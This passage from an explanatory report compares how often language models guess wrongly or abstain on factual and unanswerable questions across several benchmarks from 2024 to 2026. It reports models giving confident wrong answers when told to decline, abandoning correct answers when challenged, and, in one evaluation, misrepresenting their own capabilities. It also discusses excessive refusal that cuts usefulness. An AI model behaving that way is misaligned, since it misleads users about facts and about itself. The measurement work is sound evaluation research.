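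OpenAI described the high refusal rate as partly a strength, because it showed that the models were aware of their uncertainty, but said it also made them less useful. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the second point. The test conditions may have suited neither company's models, and OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison. Still, the difference in abstention is too large for small differences in set-up to explain, and it fits the 2024 figures, in which every Claude model abstained far more than GPT-4o.

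### Different tests in 2026

OpenAI's more recent reports on errors measure how often a model's claims are false, but do not directly show how often it declines to answer. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, a secondary account of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, reports that the share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The drop of 30 to 40 percent given in the article's text is relative to GPT-5.1. The drop from GPT-5 is about 21%.

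OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. It attributes the smaller improvement per response to GPT-5.5 making more claims in each one.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a GPT-5.4 response makes 10 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. About 40% of responses would then contain at least one error. If GPT-5.5 cuts the chance of a false claim by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 12 or 13 claims, about 39% of its responses would contain an error, so the extra claims offset most of the improvement. The card for o3 described a similar increase in claims, but on PersonQA the quality of o3's answers fell as their number rose, whereas the quality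 of GPT-5.5's claims improved.

The faster models in ChatGPT have also improved by OpenAI's measurements. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. It made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors. A model could achieve such a reduction by knowing more, searching more often, or leaving out claims it can't support. Only the last is abstention, and a rate of false claims doesn't show which of the three caused the reduction.

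OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% (lower is better). This benchmark probably doesn't continue the earlier series. The page describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. A model would fail such a test by, for example, claiming to have a tool it lacks. It could do well on the test and still invent other facts, such as the date of someone's wedding.

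*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary by hugobowne, describes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic tested factual hallucinations separately from "input" hallucinations, which presumably concern the material a user supplies. It also tested whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Since Anthropic's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low, the better results could come from either more abstention or more knowledge.

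### What company reports leave open

Companies choose which tests to report and can drop one at any time. OpenAI had good technical reasons to move away from SimpleQA, which is a poor measure of long answers or of a product that searches the web. But the switch also ended a series of results in which its flagship model still answered 40% of the questions wrong. Since GPT-5, readers have had to rely on improvements that OpenAI reports relative to its previous model, on prompts that only OpenAI has seen.

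Relative figures can also make uneven progress look steady to someone who reads only the announcements. GPT-5.2 could be 34% better than GPT-5.1 but only 21% better than GPT-5 because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

Companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so these reports can't be used to test the *Nature* study's findings about scale. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-nano as smaller than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but that doesn't give their parameter counts, and the two models may also differ in training. The tables include no raw models either, so they can't be used to check the study's clearest result, the steep fall in avoidance from raw to shaped-up models.

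SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. That would raise their scores without making them better at recalling other obscure facts or at recognizing which ones they don't know. This problem probably affects abstention less than accuracy, but a model that has memorized the answers has no need to abstain.

### Which way each developer moved

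Abstention on SimpleQA rose and fell across OpenAI's models. It was about 1% for GPT-4o, 9% for o1-preview and o1, and about zero for o3 and o4-mini. With GPT-5 it rose to 5% in the large reasoning model and to more than 50% in the small ones. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 abstained on about 4%. The large models' rates varied by less than 10 points, and some of that variation may come from changes in how OpenAI ran the test. The only large, clear rise was in the small models, from 1% to 52% in one generation. After that, OpenAI's figures show fewer false claims but not whether abstention rose or fell.

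Anthropic's models have abstained much more than OpenAI's large models whenever both took the same test. Abstention fell from 75% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 2024. It probably rose again with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, but that model's rate ranged from 33% to 81% across topics, so the rise is not certain. Claude 3 Opus abstained on 40% of questions, which is within the range for Opus 4, so the Opus line shows no clear trend. All of these numbers come from OpenAI's tests.

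OpenAI's comparisons give no factual-question result for any Google model, so they don't show whether Google's models came to abstain more or less. The launch page for Astra has a column for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the entry for the hallucination benchmark is blank, as it is for every Claude model.

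## Independent tests that penalise wrong answers

OpenAI's published SimpleQA figures stop at GPT-5, but an outside company, Artificial Analysis, has since tested most major models on a single set of questions. It launched the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025 and adds new models as developers release them. Artificial Analysis deducts a point for each wrong answer and tells models in the prompt that declining is better than being wrong. The published scores are detailed enough to estimate how many questions a model got right, got wrong and left unanswered.

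### How AA-Omniscience works

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer. One example question in their grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

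A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation, academic publications and similar sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to a particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

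Models answer from memory, without a search tool. The prompt names the topic and asks for only the answer. It also tells the model to say when it does not know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other models. Some of the grading rules are strict, so if the right answer is software version 1.5.0, "1.5" is incorrect.

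The test's hallucination rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the *Nature* study's incorrect share with *p*, the percentage of partly correct answers, added to the denominator. The *Nature* study had no "partly correct" grade. The two measures would be equal if its graders had counted partly correct answers as avoidant, but the *Nature* measure would be higher if they had counted them as correct or as wrong. The hallucination rate is therefore a slightly more lenient version of the same measure.

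The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures as the accuracy minus the net score, or as the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. The model declined or only partly answered the questions it got neither right nor wrong.

### The launch results

Of the 36 models in the first round, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows four models from that round. The correct column, the hallucination rate and Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 come from Jackson and colleagues. The other values are calculated using the arithmetic above. The word in brackets after a model's name is the setting for how much it reasons before answering.

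| Model, November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per right-or-wrong answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had the lowest hallucination rate because it attempted few questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

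The ranking depends on the penalty, as it did with SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version could subtract half a point for an error instead of a full point. With that penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus would still lead the four models in the table, but GPT-5 would overtake Haiku, with about 14 points to Haiku's 5.

No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A model's general ability also didn't reliably predict its hallucination rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability but badly on this test, while Meta's much older Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 51%, according to Jackson and colleagues.

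### Results through 2026

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. VentureBeat reported that the model's hallucination rate was 88%. It answered far more questions correctly than its rivals but still guessed at nearly all the rest, the pattern Zhou and colleagues described in 2024.

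The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, broke the pattern. In the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, it was right on 55.3% of the questions, compared with 55.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the hallucination rate fell from 91% to 50%, so wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%. The difference between the two versions is close to that between the invented models Y and Z above. A model can therefore abstain more without losing many of its right answers.

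xAI's models seem to have paid more for the same kind of change. In April 2026 Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in the test, 17%, according to Jackson and colleagues. It was not among the three models with the highest net scores, the lowest of which was 20. With a 17% rate, a model that scores 20 or less can't have got more than about 32% of the questions right, and Grok 4 had got 41% right in March. Grok 4.20 may simply be a smaller model, so the lost accuracy is not necessarily the price of its caution.

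| Results from | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% | 14 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
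| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49% | 2–4% | about half or more | 4% | at most 46 |

Several entries are calculated from two published figures, accuracy and net score. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it was wrong on 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions. That is 86% of the 43% it didn't get right. Since both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 83% and 89%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the results, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. It was therefore wrong on 22% of the questions, which is 69% of the 32% it didn't get right, or between 65% and 73% with rounding.

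For Google's two Gemini 4 models, accuracy has to be calculated from the net score and the rate instead. Carbon has a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. Argon has the lowest rate of any model, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it scored 46 or less. It therefore got at most about 49% of the questions right, got between 2% and 4% wrong, and gave no full answer to about half or more.

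GPT-5.5 answered nearly everything and gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon gave at most 4 wrong answers per 100, but also at least 8 fewer right ones than GPT-5.5. Which is more useful depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Carbon probably makes the choice easier, since it got slightly more right than GPT-5.5 had in April, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the set Carbon answered.

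The hallucination rate can stay high, or even rise, while users receive fewer wrong answers, as with o1-mini and o1-preview on SimpleQA. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 at launch and about 86% for GPT-5.5, yet wrong answers fell from 49% of questions to 37%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 48% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 61% for Opus 4.6 and about 73% for Fable 5.1 on the original questions, while wrong answers went from 31% to 33% and then down to 24%. Fable 5.1 guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer than Opus 4.1 did, but there are far fewer of those questions.

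Anthropic's larger models were the cautious ones in the 2024 and 2025 comparisons, but by late 2026 Google's were. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 (max) moved partway back towards caution. It had a net score of 48 and ranked outside the top three for accuracy (third place was 66%), so its hallucination rate can't be much above 55%.

OpenAI's latest model in the September results, GPT-6 Astra (high), also declined more than its predecessor. It led Jackson and colleagues' ranking with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was below the third-place figure of 65%, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions and declined or partly answered at least 14%, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. It is unclear from OpenAI's own reports since GPT-5 whether its models have come to abstain more, but this result suggests that Astra does, at least when the prompt invites it.

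### A low rate on its own

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026, at 1%, compared with about 73% for Fable 5.1. Judging by its name, it has about a billion parameters. It almost certainly got very little right, since six other models of about its size answered between 4% and 7% of the questions correctly in the March results. If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it declined more than 90% of the questions, and a user would learn almost nothing from it.

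Low rates among tiny models may not reflect caution. Google's Gemma 3 270M, with 270 million parameters, got fewer than 1 in 100 questions right in March and had a rate of 32%, well below GPT-5's. A model that weak may often output text that doesn't answer the question, and the grader can't mark such text wrong if it contains no claim to check. The raw models in the *Nature* study avoided questions in much the same way.

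The hallucination rate also has a technical defect. It rises when a model correctly answers a question it used to decline, which can lower the model's score on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in that index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 36 wrong and declines 4. Its hallucination rate is 90%, so it earns 6 points for accuracy and 0.5 for the rate. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it declined, it earns 6.1 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 36/39, or 92.3%, which earns only about 0.38. The total drops from 6.5 to about 6.48.

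The loss is tiny and occurs only when a model rarely declines and often guesses. Still, a correct answer should never lower a model's score, and it can't lower the net score. When the two measures disagree, the net score is the better guide, as long as a one-point penalty suits the reader's purpose.

### Model size, developer and reasoning

AA-Omniscience includes many open models, whose developers publish the parameter count. Jackson and colleagues found that the larger of these models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and that parameter count was not enough to predict the net score. Two NVIDIA models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, scored better than others of similar or larger size.

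Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers. The table uses the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, with the share of wrong answers calculated from them. The number in each Gemma 3 and Alibaba Qwen3.5 model name is its parameter count in billions (B) or millions (M). Anthropic and OpenAI keep their parameter counts secret, so the table lists Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models in the companies' own order, from small to large.

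| Family | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 1% | 36% | 37% |
| | 4B | 13% | 70% | 80% |
| | 9B | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| | 27B | 21% | 63% | 80% |
| | 122B | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| | 397B | 31% | 61% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 1% | 32% | 32% |
| | 1B | 4% | 81% | 84% |
| | 4B | 8% | 91% | 99% |
| | 27B | 12% | 78% | 90% |
| Claude 4.5, with reasoning | Haiku | 17% | 22% | 26% |
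| | Sonnet | 32% | 32% | 47% |
| | Opus | 46% | 32% | 60% |
| GPT-5 (high) | nano | 18% | 46% | 56% |
| | mini | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| | GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 82% |

Accuracy rises with size in all four families. In each, the largest model also has a higher hallucination rate than the smallest, which agrees with the *Nature* study. The number of wrong answers changes less regularly. It rises by 10 points from Haiku to Sonnet and then stays level. In Qwen3.5 it falls by 9 points between the 4B and the 397B model, although the hallucination rate rises by 9. The 397B model gave fewer wrong answers than any other Qwen model in the table except the near-useless 0.8B version, but its hallucination rate alone would make it look like Alibaba's least trustworthy model.

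Size explains much less than the choice of developer. The rate differs by only 9 points between Qwen3.5's 4B and 397B models, though the larger has about a hundred times as many parameters. Among models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, it ranges from 42% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 93% for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. The rate also doesn't rise or fall steadily with size within Llama 3.1, since it is 75% for the 70B model and was 51% for the 405B model at launch.

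Reasoning before answering also affects the rate, but the direction varies by model. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 90% without reasoning to 51% at its high setting, while the rate for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z AI, rose from 66% to 95% with reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 38% of the questions right and 38% wrong at its medium setting, and 44% right and 45% wrong at its highest. The extra reasoning turned about 13 non-answers per 100 questions into 6 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so about half of the added answers were right.

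### A second test by Google

Google's benchmark of factual accuracy reports how often a model is right, both on all questions and on those it attempts. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions that models had to answer from memory, and GPT-5 declined 13%. GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of these questions and 64.3% of those it attempted.

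The AA-Omniscience results of March 2026 are very close to those on Google's questions. Claude 4 Sonnet without reasoning declined or partly answered 46% of the AA-Omniscience questions, and GPT-5 (high) did so on 11%. GPT-5 got only 41% right on AA-Omniscience, a lower score than on Google's questions, so one might have expected it to decline fewer of Google's. The comparison covers only two models, and Claude 4 Sonnet's AA-Omniscience figure rises to 56% with reasoning on. But the match makes it less likely that the large gap between the two developers in 2025 was due to one company's questions or grader.

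### What limits the comparison

AA-Omniscience differs from Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* study mainly in its prompt, which recommends declining, whereas theirs did not mention it. A high rate is therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence here. GPT-5.5 answered more than a third of the questions wrongly even though it was told in the prompt that admitting ignorance would be better. Low rates may not carry over to ordinary chats, where Gemini 4 Carbon might decline much less. The prompt also asks for just the answer, which discourages hedges such as "probably 1963" that might have warned a reader.

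The questions are hard by design, so the share of wrong answers is a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. They are all in English, and many draw on American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models, because the phrasing may be more familiar to them. The high hallucination rates of OpenAI's models do not suggest a large advantage.

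Scores for the same model also change between editions of the results. Gemini 3 Pro's net score went from 13 to 16 by March 2026, and Grok 4's accuracy from 39% to 41%. The launch announcement gives two different rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% and 28%. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little. Some of the 2026 Claude entries are labelled "fallback", in one case with the name of an older Claude model, so a second model probably supplied some of the answers credited to Fable 5.1.

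A larger break came in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1. The company cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing those it considered saturated, presumably the ones that most strong models now get right. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the questions rather than to any decline in the models. Fable 5.1 is an exception, as its net score rose from 43 on the old version to 46 on the new one. Its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%, a small change compared with the gap between GPT-5.5's 86% in April and Carbon's 11%.

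Training on the published questions doesn't seem to have distorted scores on the new version much. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private, so a model trained on the sample would score higher on it than on the rest. Across the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

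## Questions with no answer, and models of different sizes

All the questions in AA-Omniscience and the *Nature* study have answers, which complicates comparisons between small and large models. A large model that declines fewer questions may be guessing more, or it may be able to answer more questions correctly, in which case it should decline less. Questions with no answer remove this ambiguity. For example, nobody can work out how much prednisone to give a dog from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. A model of any size should decline to give a dose, and a larger model that abstains less often on such questions is doing worse.

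Declining these questions also takes a different ability from declining hard ones. A model can decline the question about the dog by detecting a defect in the text, which gives a dose per kilogram but no weight. The text of a hard question doesn't reveal gaps in the model's knowledge, so the model has to detect them itself. False premises fall in between, because rejecting a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* requires knowledge of who wrote it.

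A model can be good at declining questions that have no answer but bad at declining answerable questions it would get wrong. GPT-4o declined about 1% of the SimpleQA questions in 2024, although it must have lacked the answer to most of them. On *AbstentionBench* it abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions, the second-highest rate among 20 models.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Researchers at Meta first published AbstentionBench in June 2025. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. The table gives an example of each kind and shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, abstained.

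| Kind | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | The current audience score of a TV series' latest season | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Missing context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
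| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |

The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing maths and science problems. One graduate-level biology problem became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in or around a cell. The problem comes from GPQA, which also supplied science questions for the *Nature* study. None of the later studies described here reuses that study's sums, anagrams or city questions.

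The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified each response as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and missed 17% of human-labeled abstentions, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. Models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the main results are their abstention rates on unanswerable questions.

### Size when the training stays the same

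AbstentionBench tests Meta's Llama 3.1 models in up to three sizes, both raw and instruction-tuned. It also tests Tülu 3, a series made by tuning the same raw Llama models in three openly documented stages. The first stage trains the model on example responses, the second on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and the third on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems. The table gives each model's average accuracy on answerable questions and its average abstention rate on unanswerable ones.

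| Training | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Accuracy, 405B | Abstained, 8B | Abstained, 70B | Abstained, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama 3.1 | 42% | 50% | – | 44% | 49% | – |
| Meta's instruction tuning | 70% | 74% | 74% | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu, examples | 65% | 70% | – | 43% | 57% | – |
| Tülu, plus preferences | 74% | 79% | – | 53% | 67% | – |
| Tülu, plus checkable tasks | 75% | 79% | – | 51% | 66% | – |

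The researchers conclude from Meta's tuned models that size has almost no effect on abstention. The largest model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but it abstained only slightly more often, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy hardly rose either, so the conclusion may partly reflect the use of questions on which size makes little difference to either measure.

The Tülu models support that conclusion less well. At every stage, the 70B model abstained 14 or 15 points more often than the 8B model. Some of this gap may come from the training data, which included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench. The larger model may have learned more from them. Even so, how much size helps appears to depend on the tuning that follows. The larger model did not abstain much less than the smaller one in any of the five rows, contrary to what the fall in avoidance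 in the *Nature* study might suggest.

Larger models also did better in a study of models that answer questions about what a robot sees. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions that the viewers might ask a robot. Of these, 32.4% could not be answered from the video. Some asked what was inside a closed box, or what was on "the white cabinet" in a room with several. The researchers then built a test from 1,636 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones.

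Wu and colleagues ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. In the table, the share of answerable questions that each model declined is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 11.9% | 11.7 points |
| 4B | 27.9% | 6.7% | 21.3 points |
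| 8B | 33.9% | 7.5% | 26.5 points |
| 32B | 31.3% | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Wu and colleagues write that larger models within a family are better at abstaining. The difference column supports this up to 8B, where the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined stopped rising. A model that declined at random would decline answerable and unanswerable questions equally often, so the widening gap means the larger models were better at telling them apart. The 32B model mostly declined fewer questions of both kinds than the 8B model.

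This pattern does not hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 43% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-4o 32%, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL 29%, GPT-5 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. People declined 91%. Claude's score is so low that it probably reflects how the model handles this set-up more than its general ability. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) reports that the same Claude model responded appropriately to 42% of 2,600 unsolvable maths problems in a text-only test, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 40% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Mistral was about as good as GPT-4o at spotting unsolvable problems even though it scored much lower on the solvable ones (85% against 97%).

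### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

In the *Nature* study, tuning removed much of the models' avoidance on questions with answers. On AbstentionBench, Meta's tuning raised the abstention rate from 44% to 66% for the 8B model and from 49% to 64% for the 70B model. The two results are compatible because most of the avoidance that tuning removed in the *Nature* study was irrelevant text. When a question has no answer, a relevant response is often to point that out or ask for the missing detail.

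Tuning didn't help with every kind of question. After Tülu's first tuning stage, the model abstained much less often when the context lacked a necessary detail, and the later stages did not make up the loss. The researchers suggest that the example responses used for training include few questions of this kind. If so, the model had many examples of answering from a context but hardly any of pointing out that the context was incomplete.

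Training a model to reason at length had a worse effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that their developers had started from:

- DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B.
- s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, the highest rate in the test.

The paper's headline average drop of 24% is therefore a drop of 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points in the two pairs.

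One problem is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but it omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths, and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, then gave one of the options as its final answer. Other reasoning texts also contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers, so the models had often produced the relevant objection before answering anyway.

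The procedure may have made this worse. The researchers capped the reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, so a model that reached the cap could not continue. For s1.1, they also added the words "Final Answer:" before its conclusion, which encourages the model to answer. But s1.1 also abstained less on one set of unsolvable maths problems when the researchers let it reason for longer, and the added words are a less likely explanation for that.

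Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. On the altered GPQA questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, 78% at the default and 60% at the highest. In the robot study, reasoning lowered the 32B Qwen model's abstention rate from 31.3% to 21.7% but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

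### Telling a model that it may abstain

AbstentionBench also tested a system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or was based on a mistake. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more unanswerable questions, without declining many more answerable ones.

Wu and colleagues had much less success with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They tried a short note saying that the question might require abstention, then a detailed prompt describing five reasons to abstain. The right-hand column again comes from their precision and recall.

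| Prompt | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6% | 8.6% |
| Short note | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Detailed reasons | 61.9% | 41.2% |

The two columns stay 18 to 21 points apart throughout. The prompts made the model decline more often but did not make it better at judging when it should. A different system, which explores a simulated home before answering, declined nearly all the unanswerable questions and every answerable one when given the detailed prompt.

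The two studies may disagree because the defects are in different places. The defect in "When did we last miss the tournament?" can be seen from the question alone, whereas "What is on the white cabinet?" is defective only if the room has more than one. Wu and colleagues found that training on examples made the same 7B model decline 83% of unanswerable questions, up from 27%. But it did equally well when they replaced the images with random ones, and slightly better (86%) with no images. It had learned which phrasings tend to go with unanswerable questions, such as those that begin with "who". A model can therefore score high on a test of unanswerable questions by recognizing a type of question, without checking whether the particular question has an answer.

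Lachenmaier and colleagues also challenged each response with a question such as "Are you sure?" DeepSeek R1 Distill had first responded appropriately to only 18% of the unsolvable problems, but it corrected about half of its failures after a challenge. However, it kept only 57% of its correct answers to solvable problems when asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept at least 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also about three quarters of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones. A user who doesn't already know whether a problem has a solution would learn little from either model's reaction.

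### Obscure subjects

Models of different sizes still need to be compared on answerable but obscure questions, because unanswerable questions can't show whether a model declines when it lacks a fact. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates such questions from Wikidata, an open database. Its program picks a random entry and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of Robin Williams. An automated filter then sorts the responses into abstentions, those that match a description of the subject, and those that don't.

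Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B are almost the same size and recognized equally many subjects, each giving a matching response to 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and gave a mismatched response to the other 30.0%. Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and gave a mismatched response to 58.7%. Like the invented models Y and Z above, they have equal knowledge but very unequal numbers of errors. Neither size nor knowledge can explain this difference, which leaves the developers' choices of data and training as the explanation.

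Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, including several pairs from one developer. The table gives shares of all responses, calculated from their published rates. The last column gives mismatched responses as a share of all responses that did not match, which is the nearest equivalent here to the *Nature* study's incorrect share.

| Model | Matched | Abstained | Mismatched | Mismatched share of non-matching |
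|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 31% | 30% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 38% | 7% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 39% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 14% | 50% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72% | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 42% |

The larger model of each pair recognized far more subjects. In the three open families, the larger model also gave mismatched responses less often, but GPT-5 gave them slightly more often than GPT-5 mini. Only the GPT-5 pair fits the 2024 pattern, in which the more capable model answers a larger share of the questions it can't get right. The larger Llama abstained more often than the smaller one. The Qwen3 pair is a weaker comparison because the 235B model is a later, retrained version.

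On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, the largest model of each family had a higher hallucination rate than the smallest. KGHaluBench's scoring is looser, since a response about the right person with the wrong birthplace counts as a match. When Robertson and colleagues checked the individual facts, about 40% of the responses from the large commercial models had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. Counting those as errors would raise the figures for the larger models most, because they produced the most matching responses. The filter's results also differed from human judgments about one time in five.

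Meta's later Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 6% of the questions, compared with 31% and 38% for the two Llama 3.1 models. One of those two is fifty times the size of the other, but their rates differed by only 7 points, so Meta's changes between releases probably mattered more than size.

The same test shows that the skill of Alibaba's models of that generation at spotting defective questions didn't carry over well to declining questions about unfamiliar subjects. Qwen2.5 72B, a larger relative of the model that abstained most often on AbstentionBench, declined only 3% of the questions about unfamiliar subjects and gave mismatched responses to more than half.

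### Fifteen models on statistics exams

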